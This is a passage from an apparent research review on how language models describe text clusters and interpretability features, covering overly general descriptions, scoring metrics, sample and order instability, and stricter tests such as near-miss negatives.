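- If hundreds of proposals all name the preferred feature, and do so whichever feature separates the groups, the describer's expectations are the main cause.
- If the proposals are varied but wrong, and the describer finds the rule once a regression has selected the feature and supplied examples of it, the search is the main cause.
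- If the describer still fails with those examples, it cannot recognise the feature or put it into words, and better selection would not help.

The results from *HypoBench* fit more than one of these outcomes. HypoGeniC scores its hypotheses on labelled examples, so this kind of check did not prevent the drop. But the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the models proposed the right rule and discarded it or never proposed it.

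## Are the rules too general or too hedged to be wrong?

A description can be true of every text in a cluster and still be useless, because it is also true of most other texts. A language model can produce such a description by naming a broader category, such as "animals" for a cluster about pets. It can also join several possibilities with "or", or add hedges such as "often", "may" and "various".

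The table shows the rule "is about cooking", from the invented cluster of instructions, loosened in each of these ways. The figures for the looser versions are also invented.

| Rule | True inside (of 100) | True outside (of 100) | Recall | Precision | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is about cooking | 80 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Is about home life | 92 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Is about cooking, cars, computers or travel | 95 | 35 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
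| May be about cooking | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Every change raises recall and lowers precision. Loosening a rule cannot lower recall, because every text that matched before still matches. A test that uses only cluster members measures only recall, so it would rank these four rules in exactly the wrong order.

The figures for the hedged rule assume that the checker takes "may" literally. A checker that ignores the word would give the rule the same scores as "is about cooking". The score of a rule with "often" also depends partly on how the checker reads the hedge, because "often" turns a claim about each text into a claim about the group, which no single text can contradict.

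### Two tests for the scores themselves

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) studied which scores go down when a description of a single network unit, such as a neuron, is too general or too narrow. They define a unit as anything that assigns one number to each input. Cluster membership fits this definition because it assigns 1 to texts inside the cluster and 0 to texts outside. The study did not test clusters, but its arithmetic for on/off units applies to them directly.

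The opening example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit responds only to pets, so it is active on the first three. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both activate the unit and match the description, divided by the number that do either.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
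| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU identifies "pet" as the right description. Recall scores "animal" just as high, and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat". This matters because researchers often show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this procedure measures only recall.

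They turned the example into two tests. Both start with a list of whether the correct description is true of each input. The Missing Labels test changes each "true" to "false" with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test changes randomly chosen "false" entries to "true" until the number of "true" entries has doubled, which imitates a description that is too general. A sound score should fall in both cases. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

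The researchers ran the tests on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The table covers 11 of the 18 scores they tested and gives, for each, the percentage of real units whose score fell.

| Score | Missing Labels | Extra Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
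| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 95.6 | 99.5 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 |

Only the last five passed. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead of cosine similarity, because adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations ruins the results of cosine similarity.

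Random extra labels are an artificial kind of generality, so the researchers repeated the test with real broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Recall again never fell, and F1 fell for 99.8% of units. Balanced accuracy still failed the test, although it fell for 64.5% of units, compared with none when the extra labels were random. It probably fell more often because a real broader category often more than doubles the number of matches.

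### Why rare clusters hide general rules

The result for balanced accuracy also applies to validity, because balanced accuracy equals (1 + validity) / 2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives for which a description is true (p) and the share of negatives for which it is false (1 − q). It is the same as the classification accuracy that Zhong and colleagues used in 2022.

Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. Let γ be the share of the whole collection that belongs to the cluster. A rule that matches every member and an equal number of outsiders has p = 1 and q = γ / (1 − γ), so

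validity = 1 − γ / (1 − γ).

A rule twice as broad as it should be always has a precision of 0.5, since half of what it matches is wrong. But its validity is 0.89 if the cluster makes up 10% of the collection, 0.99 at 1%, and 0.999 at 0.1%. In the BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues, which produced 1,000 clusters, the average cluster held 0.1% of the tokens. At that size, the rule gets almost the same validity as a perfect one.

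F1 has the same weakness if the researcher tests equal numbers of texts from inside and outside the cluster. For a cluster that makes up 1% of the collection, the doubled rule has an F1 of 0.67 on the whole collection but 0.995 on an equal sample. Only about one in a hundred random outsiders matches the rule, so the sample contains hardly any of its errors. A researcher can correct for the sampling with

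precision = γp / (γp + (1 − γ)q),

but needs a large sample of outsiders to estimate such a small q.

The top-and-random sample in the table has a similar bias. It consisted of 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 random ones, which makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues use this to explain why even the most confident of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL had high error rates in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), although they had scored well on a top-and-random sample. The 2023 paper tested whether each neuron responded to all the texts its explanation covered and only to those.

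A score that fails a test can still catch many wrong descriptions, because their errors are large. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones for units whose function they knew, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81, and precision and balanced accuracy 0.80, but recall reached only 0.67. A researcher who mainly worries about descriptions that are slightly too general has more reason to avoid balanced accuracy and validity, at least with random outsiders.

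### Vague words and missing features

The form in which a describer receives the data affects how vague its description is. *LangLasso* describes a tool in which a user circles a group of points on a map of a dataset and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, explains how the group differs from the rest. The researchers compared three prompting strategies on four datasets:

- The statistics strategy gives the model a summary of each feature, such as its mean, its range and a measure of how far the group differs from the other points.
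- The subsample strategy gives it the raw rows for a random 20% of the points inside and outside the group.
- The full-data strategy gives it every row.

The vaguest wording came from the subsample strategy. In one group of bank customers, everyone had a personal loan. The model reported 100% when it was given statistics, but wrote that a loan "is very common" when it was given the subsample. It also described penguins in terms of "extreme biometric values".

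With the subsample strategy, the model also missed real differences. Of the customers without a housing loan, 57% opened a deposit account, compared with 36.6% of those who had one. The model repeatedly reported this difference when it had the statistics, but never when it had the sample. For another group, one of three trials with the subsample left out the account balance, although it averaged about €781 inside the group and €1,612 outside. The same response gave a definite value of −1 for a variable whose mean was 0.36. A reader with the data can catch that mistake, but almost no check could show that "very common" is wrong.

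The full-data strategy produced richer stories with fewer figures, using phrases such as "many high-income couples without children". It could not run on two of the four datasets because they exceeded the model's token limit. Statistics did not always prevent vagueness. For a group that mixed several penguin species, the model mentioned "broad variability" but did not identify the mixture.

The evaluation was qualitative, and the researchers did not count vague phrases. It also favours the statistics strategy, since a model can copy "100%" from a table but cannot justifiably infer it from a fifth of the rows. "Very common" may be an appropriate hedge when the model sees only that sample. The datasets were all tables. Text has no ready-made columns to summarise, so a researcher would first need features, such as those from a sparse autoencoder, to use this strategy on a text cluster.

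### Topics that fit the whole collection

Other evidence comes from tools that summarise large collections by topic. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, tested whether such tools help people learn what a collection contains. They used summaries of US congressional bills and 2,000 science fiction plots that a language model had written around 16 themes. The 120 participants answered questions that required information from many documents, first unaided and then with one of four tools:

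- LDA, an older statistical method, lists keywords for each topic.
- TopicGPT and LLooM have language models write the topics.
- BASS has a language model suggest labels, which the user can accept, change or reject.

TopicGPT produced 73 topics for the bills but only one for the stories, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics such as "Non-Human Intelligence". The main label is true of almost any science fiction story, so it cannot help a reader tell one group of stories from another. LLooM had the opposite problem, producing 269 topics for the same stories.

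Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to list topics for each collection without showing it any documents. Over 95% of its topics for the bills were in the official list, but none of its topics for the stories matched the planned themes. With only two collections, this only suggests that a describer may fall back on a general label when its prior contains nothing more suitable.

Li and colleagues conclude that overly generic topics make it hard for users to learn much about specialised collections. Their measurements only partly support this. Nearly every group gave better and more consistent answers after using its tool, and the tools differed significantly only in the quality of answers about the stories. But each tool had just 15 users per collection, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

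Judges who compared pairs of answers preferred those written with BASS for both the bills and the stories. For the bills, they also preferred answers written with any of the model-based tools to those written with LDA, but TopicGPT ranked lower for the stories. BASS users accepted 93% of the suggested labels for the bills and 62% for the stories, so they intervened more where the model's topics were poor. They also complained about the effort.

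In the study of the bills, 13% of TopicGPT's users, 7% of BASS's and 5% of LLooM's copied topic descriptions word for word into their answers. Copying makes answers more consistent with each other, and the study counted consistency as a sign of learning.

### When a general description is right

A general label is correct if the cluster is general. If the unit in the six-image example had responded to all the animals, "animal" would have been the right description and "pet" would have been too narrow. A researcher who divides a large collection into ten clusters should expect broader labels than one who divides it into 1,000. Whether a label is too general also depends on what lies outside the cluster. "Science and Technology", for example, would work well for separating the stories from the bills.

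A description that lists alternatives joined by "or" can also be correct. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, so a description that names only one is too narrow. Adding an alternative raises validity when it brings in a larger share of the positives than of the negatives, and the list becomes evasive when its items do the reverse.

Very narrow rules fail in the opposite way, with high precision and low recall. Movva and colleagues found that a describer is especially likely to write such rules when it sees only the strongest examples of a feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) offers guidelines for explanations that hold across a wider range of the texts that activate a feature. A researcher who only pushes for more specific wording may replace rules that are too general with rules that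 are too narrow.

### Making a description easier to refute

Researchers have mostly tried to prevent overly general descriptions by comparing a group with similar groups. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, noted in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision and proposed taking them from similar features instead. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that explanations tended to be too broad. The researchers test each explanation against sentences that resemble the positive examples, and report that a structured format with repeated revision improved the explanations. *From High Recall to High Utility* (2026), which groups statements of customer needs, proposes judging a cluster's keywords by how well they cover its members and whether neighbouring clusters get different keywords.

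Comparing neighbours can also show that a cluster has no sensible boundary. In *DECODE* (2026), a participant compared two features. One responded only to "state", and the other seemed to respond to every other word beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". Each feature's existing explanation looked accurate on its own, and the participant saw the odd split only by comparing them. An accurate description of the second feature would have to exclude "state", however arbitrary that sounds.

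A describer can also look for counterexamples to its own rule. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that GPT-4's explanations were too broad. OpenAI reports that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its explanations based on how the neurons responded. But a model can miss the counterexamples that matter. EleutherAI gives the example of a broad explanation about the word "stop", where a model might write sentences with "don't stop" but none with "won't stop".

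Another check is to write new texts from the description and see whether the model under study treats them as members. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tried this with a feature that an existing explanation linked to web development instructions. Texts written from that explanation did not activate the feature at all, while texts written from a narrower one, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. This is good evidence against the broad explanation but weaker evidence for the narrow one, because texts generated from a description cannot reveal members that the description leaves out. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same criticism of such tests and suggest also measuring recall separately.

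Researchers can also restrict the wording. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues cut off each proposal at the first comma or full stop, which left one claim to check. If a cluster needs several claims, researchers can score each one separately to see which ones help describe the cluster. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters explanations with a judge model, which is instructed to be strict about words such as "things" and "terms" and to accept a comma-separated list only if its items describe a single property.

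No one seems to have measured how much a ban on hedges alone improves cluster descriptions. Such a ban would not have caught "Science and Technology", which contains no hedge, and it may address a fairly small share of errors. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a forum post, checked explanations of 50 features by hand. Nineteen failed at least one criterion, but only three of those failed because they were unclear or too wordy. Where a hedge reflects a real mixture, deleting it makes the description false. It would be better to replace "often about cooking" with the counts, 80 of 100 texts inside the cluster and 4 of 100 outside.

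## Would other samples, another order or a longer prompt give another description?

A language model describes a cluster from a sample of its texts, given in a particular order in a prompt of limited length. Changing the sample, the order or the prompt length may change the description. Some variation can help researchers who check descriptions, because it gives them more candidates to rank. But a researcher who generates only one description cannot tell whether it reflects the cluster or the particular prompt.

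The most direct evidence comes from Movva and colleagues, who had GPT-4o name the same feature ten times from different samples and found that the names varied widely in F1. Some of that variation might have appeared even with identical samples, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

### Which texts the describer reads

In the invented cluster of instructions, 80% of the texts are recipes. If the describer reads n random texts, the probability that all of them are recipes is 0.8ⁿ. The table also gives the probability of seeing at most one non-recipe, and of missing a subgroup that makes up 5% of a cluster.

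| Texts shown | All are recipes | At most one is not a recipe | A 5% subgroup is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.13 |

These figures assume a large cluster, and are somewhat smaller if the 20 texts come from a cluster of only 100. The middle column matters because a describer that reads nineteen recipes and one guide to changing a tyre may reasonably treat the guide as a misplaced text, since real clusters do contain them.

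Only 4% of texts outside the cluster are about cooking, so a random sample of five includes none with probability 0.82 (0.96⁵). With five texts from each side, "is about cooking" therefore separates the examples perfectly in about 27% of prompts (0.33 × 0.82). With twenty from each side, it does so in about 0.5%. The correct rule also fits these misleading prompts, so the describer could give either rule, depending on its bias.

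In 2022, Zhong and colleagues could fit only five texts from each side into GPT-3's short prompt, but they made up for the small samples by drawing many of them. The chance that ten random samples of five texts from the invented cluster would all contain only recipes is about 1 in 70,000.

However, two of their three pools held only the texts that a classifier sorted most confidently. A classifier might be most confident about recipes, because words such as "flour" and "oven" are rare elsewhere. Every draw from those two pools could then consist of recipes, so drawing again would not help.

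### Typical and extreme examples

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares three ways of choosing examples for a sparse autoencoder feature. The describer, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, read either the passages that activated the feature most strongly, a random sample of all passages that activated it, or a sample spread evenly over ten levels of activation. The researchers tested descriptions of more than 500 features. For each feature, they used 100 passages that activated it, ten from each level, and 100 that did not.

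Explanations written from the strongest examples were short and specific. They were better at excluding passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed more passages that activated it weakly. On average they scored lower than explanations from the other two methods, which scored about the same. Spreading the examples over all ten levels sometimes made the explanation too broad to be meaningful. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have shown that the narrow explanations miss weakly activating passages.

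In a K-means cluster, closeness to the centre is the nearest equivalent of strong activation. A language model that is given only the most central texts has little evidence of where the cluster ends. If recipes lie near the centre and printer manuals near the edge, the model will probably describe only the recipes.

### Drawing the examples again

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* contains a larger test of repeated draws, again on sparse autoencoder features and not clusters. The researchers aimed for about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured how far each feature kept its score. Their measure, the intraclass correlation, is

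ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps the same score. An ICC near 0 means the features do not differ consistently, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table covers two of the study's four scores, detection and simulation. In detection, a checker judges which passages activate the feature, much like in a sorting test for clusters. In simulation, it predicts the activation of every token.

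| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Source of the texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Describer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Paraphrase of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Drawing new examples from the same collection almost completely reordered the features by score, while changing the model that wrote the descriptions had a much smaller effect. For detection, simulation and one other score, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. A researcher who kept only the "well-described" features would therefore have kept different ones each time, even though the average score hardly changed.

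The descriptions may have changed much less than the scores. Their meaning stayed similar by automatic measures, and paraphrasing them had little effect on detection or simulation. Much of the instability therefore probably came from the passages used for scoring. The study shows that a score from a single draw is unreliable, but it doesn't show that the describer wrote a different rule each time. It used only one scoring model, Gemini Flash.

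Statistical selection avoids some of this variation, but not the variation that comes from naming the features. Earlier research cited in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when training starts from different random values.

### The order of the texts

No one seems to have published a test that reorders the examples of a cluster and compares the resulting descriptions. The closest evidence in the studies above comes from Jiang and colleagues, who had a language model read the same 1,000 texts in ten shuffled orders. The model found the planted combinations in only some runs, but they did not separate the effect of order from the model's ordinary variation between runs. The rest of the evidence comes from other tasks and applies only by analogy.

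Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 four labelled examples in all 24 possible orders. On a sentiment task, some orders led to more than 85% accuracy and others to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. With GPT-2, adding examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the differences between orders. One order led to 88.7% accuracy with one version of GPT-2 but only 51.6% with a smaller version. Most of the bad orders made the model choose one label far too often.

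In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of reordering examples and choosing different ones. They used open models with up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 Nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each task they made ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 new questions. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 0.0197 across orders and 0.0225 across sets, about two percentage points in both cases. GPT-5 Nano was slightly more sensitive to order (0.0234) than to the choice of examples (0.0198).

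Both averages include the effect of a particular example being in a particular position, which makes them more alike. The choice of examples also mattered more, relative to order, when the model had to write an answer than when it had to choose a label. Describing a cluster is also a writing task, but the written answers in this study were mostly solutions to maths problems.

The spread of two percentage points is in an average over 500 answers. A description is a single answer, and it could change completely from one order to the next even if the describer did equally well on average. Researchers also have no standard order to adopt. Li and colleagues could find a good order for a dataset by testing up to 128 orders on separate examples, but the best order for one set of maths problems did about as well as a random order on another set.

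Summarising several documents is more like describing a cluster, because the model has to sum up a whole group of texts. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) had models summarise film reviews and clinical trials. They shuffled each group of inputs 100 times, or ten times for GPT-4 to save money. Other software then estimated how positive each film summary was and whether each medical summary reported a significant effect of the treatment.

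For many of the models, changing the order of the same trials changed whether the summary reported a significant effect. GPT-4 varied less than most. Some of the apparent reversals may have been measurement errors, because the software agreed with the statistical result for only 68.6% of summaries written by people. Most of the models were small systems trained for summarising, and all are now old. Still, the study shows that order can change a summary's conclusion as well as its phrasing.

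The same models often changed their summaries too little when the reviews changed. DeYoung and colleagues removed between 10% and 100% of a film's positive reviews, then did the same with the negative ones. The tone of the summaries generally didn't change substantially unless the reviews shifted a lot. A model with this weakness might write "is about cooking" whether recipes made up 60% or 95% of its sample.

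### More texts or more of each text

"Context size" can mean the number of examples in the prompt or the amount of text shown around each token. In a prompt of fixed length, increasing one reduces the other. The describer in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* read 40 passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens in total. Five passages of 256 tokens would fill the same space, but the chance of seeing only recipes in the invented cluster would rise from 0.0001 to 0.33.

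In that study, showing more examples raised the scores slightly, and slightly changing the passage length made little difference. The researchers expected their method to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text and left those for later work, so the result does not show that 32 tokens are enough for every cluster. A passage of that length can show that a text uses commands, but usually not that it takes the reader through a task from start to finish. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, even a few surrounding lines of code would probably have ruled out "Opening Bracket" for the "<" signs.

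Changing the length of the passages that the model under study reads can also change which tokens belong together. With passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features in one large autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% stayed inactive. A new description at a different passage length may therefore describe a different group of tokens, and is not necessarily a sign of instability.

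Current models accept much longer prompts than GPT-3 did, so sampling error from showing only five texts is now easy to avoid. However, the describer may not make good use of the additional texts. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the model that read all 1,000 texts still missed some rare patterns. The models that Liu, Wan and Liu tested also failed to exclude irrelevant attributes after reading as many as 200 items.

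### Combining several samples

A researcher can also split the reading among several prompts and combine the answers. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) describes a system that does this for a whole collection of texts. Six or seven copies of a language model, called proposers, each read a random sample and draft a set of clusters with descriptions. Each proposer gets slightly different instructions, such as to draw fine distinctions or to group texts by action instead of object.

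Another copy merges the drafts. When clusters seem to match, it reads a few of their texts to check. If only one proposer found a cluster, the system keeps it but marks it as less certain. An auditor then tries to assign texts that no earlier step has used, and further copies investigate any problems. The system can finish only when the auditor has assigned at least five texts to every cluster.

Löwe and Silcock varied the number of proposers and the size of their samples on seven collections with 473 labelled clusters in total. The table shows the difference between the number of clusters found and the correct number, summed over the collections.

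| Setting | Error after the first merge | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 proposers | – | 50 |
| 4–5 proposers | – | 33 |
| 6–7 proposers, normal samples | 26 | 21 |
| 8–9 proposers | – | 58 |
| 6–7 proposers, half-size samples | 57 | 19 |
| 6–7 proposers, double-size samples | 47 | 25 |

Larger samples did not improve the first merge, and the later checks removed most of the differences between sample sizes. Löwe and Silcock consider six or seven proposers the best number, because too few miss rare categories and too many produce conflicting drafts. But they ran each setting only once. When they repeated the normal setting three times, the number of clusters found in one collection of forum titles had a standard deviation of 20, so the table is not enough to establish which setting is best.

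The repeated runs also show that merging does not guarantee stability. One collection contained 1,000 requests that fitted none of its labelled categories. The system put 711 of them into clusters in one run and 109 in another, because it sometimes invented categories for them, such as general knowledge.

Agreement between proposers is useful evidence, but they all use the same model and may share a mistaken expectation. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If six proposers each read 20 texts, a real subgroup that makes up 1% of the collection has a 30% chance of appearing in none of the samples and a 40% chance of appearing in only one. Marking clusters as less certain when proposers disagree would therefore flag many that are real but rare.

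The system creates groups rather than explaining existing ones, so a researcher with a fixed cluster would have to adapt it. The simplest adaptation would collect rules from several draws and let a checker rank them, as Zhong and colleagues did. Merging the rules into one sentence is riskier. "Is about cooking" and "is about car repair" could become "is about practical matters", which omits the fact that the texts all give instructions.

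### A test of stability

To test whether a description is stable, a researcher can set aside texts from inside and outside the cluster that the describer will never see, then ask for new descriptions under controlled changes:

1. Run the original prompt several times without changing anything, to measure the describer's ordinary variation.
2. Draw new examples, keeping their number and the instructions the same.
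3. Return to the original examples and shuffle them within each group.
4. Restore the original order and rewrite the instructions without changing their meaning.
5. Change the number of examples and the length of each one, in separate runs.

The same checker then applies every description to the texts that were set aside. For any two descriptions, the overlap is

overlap = texts that both select / texts that at least one selects.

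The researcher should compare the texts that the descriptions select, not their wording. "Gives cooking instructions" and "gives instructions" look alike, but the first leaves out a fifth of the invented cluster. "Gives step-by-step instructions" and "addresses the reader with commands" share no important words but select almost the same texts. Applying the same description twice shows how much of any disagreement comes from the checker.

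If the overlap falls only when the examples change, larger samples or several draws should help. If shuffling the examples lowers it, the researcher can collect proposals from several orders. If rewriting the instructions lowers it, the prompt is probably biasing the describer towards one kind of answer. These conclusions hold only if the fall is larger than the variation from step 1.

High overlap means little when the descriptions are broad. Two unrelated rules that each fit 90% of the texts would overlap by about 0.82 by chance, compared with 0.05 for two rules that each fit 10%. The Stability Check proposed in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also accounts for chance overlap. It compares the best-scoring features across draws and requires at least twice the overlap expected by chance, along with an ICC of at least 0.5. It tests the scores, not which texts a description selects, and the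 researchers note that passing it does not guarantee validity.

Restricting the language of descriptions can also make them more consistent. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free sentences with a structured language for describing features. They report shorter, more consistent descriptions with about the same accuracy. Consistent wording makes descriptions easier to compare, but a describer can repeat a wrong rule just as easily in a structured language.

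A description can also be stable because the describer is not responding to the texts. Redrawing or shuffling the sample won't change a stock hypothesis, and it may not change a description based on a pool that contains only recipes. The test therefore needs a change that should make a difference, such as replacing the recipes with guides to changing tyres and setting up printers. If the describer still answers "is about cooking", it is not describing its examples, but if it answers "gives step-by-step instructions" for both samples, it has found something they share.

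## Do high scores show that a description is faithful?

A high score means a description did well with a particular checker on a particular set of texts. Many wrong descriptions would score just as well on an easy test, and some good ones score badly when the test is hard.

### From lenient tests to strict ones

The table lists seven tests, roughly from the most lenient to the strictest. The examples refer to the invented cluster of instructions.

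| Test | What the researcher does | An error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reader approval | Shows people the description next to some members | A label that also fits most other texts |
| Model checker, same texts | Has a model apply the description to the texts the describer read | "Is about cooking", if the describer happened to read only recipes |
| Model checker, new texts | Has a model apply it to unseen members and random outsiders | A rule that is only correlated with the real one |
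| Human checkers | Has people judge the unseen texts | The same correlated rule, and mistakes that people share |
| Near-miss negatives | Uses outsiders that resemble the members | A rule that fails on a kind of text missing from the test |
| Newly written texts | Has a model write texts that fit the description, then checks whether the clustered model places them in the cluster | A rule that leaves out part of the cluster |
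| Shuffled controls | Repeats the scoring with descriptions or texts from the wrong clusters | A partly correct rule, which easily beats a description of another cluster |

The order is only approximate because the tests catch different errors. Human checkers correct a model's misreadings, for example, but they find random negatives just as easy as a model does. Shuffled controls come last because they apply to all the other tests. They show the score a description gets when it is unrelated to the texts.

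Strict tests are still fairly uncommon. Feldhus and Kopf note that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related ones, and they call for "stress tests" with adversarial or unfamiliar texts. They also warn that when a model scores the descriptions, a high score may reflect the model's ability to match patterns rather than the quality of the description.

### Scores from a model and from people

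Zhong and colleagues (2023) had both a model and people score the same descriptions. Their system had produced 3,296 descriptions of differences between sets of texts, and the researchers picked 21 that looked useful and seemed likely to pass a check by crowdworkers. Three workers rated how certain they were that a description was true of a text, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The model had accepted all 21 descriptions, but only 13 passed a significance test based on the workers' ratings.

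The study's main table gives both validity scores for five of the thirteen.

| Description | Where it is more often true | Model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | Obama's speeches, compared with Trump's | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Calls illegal immigrants criminals | Trump's speeches, compared with Obama's | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Has an informal tone | Texts that one of two classifiers got wrong | 0.24 | 0.08 |
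| Mentions lack of legroom | Reviews of a low-price airline, compared with its parent company | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Mentions children or family | Women's happy moments, compared with men's | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The model's score was higher than the human score every time, averaging 0.25 against 0.11. The model was better at ranking the descriptions than at scoring them, with a rank correlation of 71% between the two sets of scores across all thirteen. This makes it useful for deciding what to check next, but not for estimating how well a description fits.

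The model scored the half of the texts that the system had used to write and select its descriptions, while the crowdworkers scored texts from the other half. Selection inflates the model's score, because a description that happens to fit those texts is more likely to be kept. But the published p-values imply sampling errors of only about 0.02 and 0.04 in the two scores for the first description in the table, so selection and chance are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.19.

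Errors by the checkers probably explain more of it. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share a of the texts that a description does not fit and wrongly rejects a share b of those that it does. If both shares are the same inside and outside the cluster, then

measured validity = (1 − a − b) × true validity.

Errors of this kind can only bring a score closer to zero. For them to explain the whole gap for the first description, the crowdworkers' a and b would have to add up to 0.54, even if the model had made no mistakes. That is a lot for fairly simple sentences, though cautious certainty ratings would have the same effect as errors. The model's mistakes may instead have differed between the two groups. For instance, a model that reads any complaint about a seat as a complaint about legroom would produce a higher score if passengers of the low-price airline complained more about seats.

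People can make the same sort of mistake. Zhong and colleagues warn that crowdworkers who associate women with family may think women's accounts mention family when they don't. Some judgements also require expertise, such as deciding whether a report of drug use mentions a psychedelic.

The gap matters more when researchers train a model to raise its own score. Zhong and colleagues tried this with Flan-T5, an open model from Google, on groups of four texts from text clusters. The model generated several descriptions per group and scored them on the texts in its prompt. The researchers trained it on the highest-scoring descriptions. Its own score rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but the human score rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

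The human score improved significantly, so the training helped somewhat. But the model's score improved five times as much, so relying on it alone would overstate the gain. By the study's definitions, the two scores also come from different halves of the data, and with only four texts in a group, many rules fit by accident. Some of the apparent gain may be overfitting, and some may come from wording that the model tends to accept.

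### Near-miss negatives

A researcher who replaced the model with people would still accept "is about cooking". The next table adds a second test to the original one, which used random outsiders. The second test uses 100 food texts that give no instructions, such as restaurant reviews and essays about regional dishes.

| Rule | True inside | True of random texts | True of food texts | Validity, random texts | Validity, food texts |
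|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is about cooking | 80 | 4 | 98 | 0.76 | −0.18 |
| Gives step-by-step instructions | 97 | 5 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The cooking rule now has negative validity because it fits the outsiders better than the members. The instructions rule scores slightly higher than before because the checker classifies even fewer of the food texts as instructions.

It makes sense to report both the score of 0.76 and the score of −0.18. The cooking rule still distinguishes most members from random texts, which might be enough for a researcher who only needs a rough filter. But the food texts show that a text about food can easily lie outside the cluster, so being about food cannot be what puts a text inside it.

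A set of near misses tests only the differences it contains. The food texts contain neither step-by-step instructions nor commands, so they cannot distinguish "gives step-by-step instructions" from "addresses the reader with commands". Advertisements that tell readers to order today would be a better test, because they contain commands but no step-by-step instructions. The researcher has to suspect a rival rule before choosing such texts.

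Using similar sentences as negatives, as Ma and colleagues did in their 2025 paper, reduces this reliance on guesswork. They report that such negatives refute explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. To test a cluster description, a researcher could use the items outside the cluster whose vectors lie closest to its centre, without first suspecting cooking or anything else.

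*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applies this idea to features that supposedly represent reasoning. The researchers argue that selecting features by comparing reasoning with other text may pick up cues that tend to accompany reasoning. They test for this by inserting tokens into texts and having a language model look for counterexamples. The same concern applies to the reasoning clusters of Venhoff and colleagues. A cluster labelled "Applying Known Formulas" might depend on a few stock phrases, and a good near miss would use those phrases in a passage that applies no formula.

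### High-scoring descriptions on a harder test

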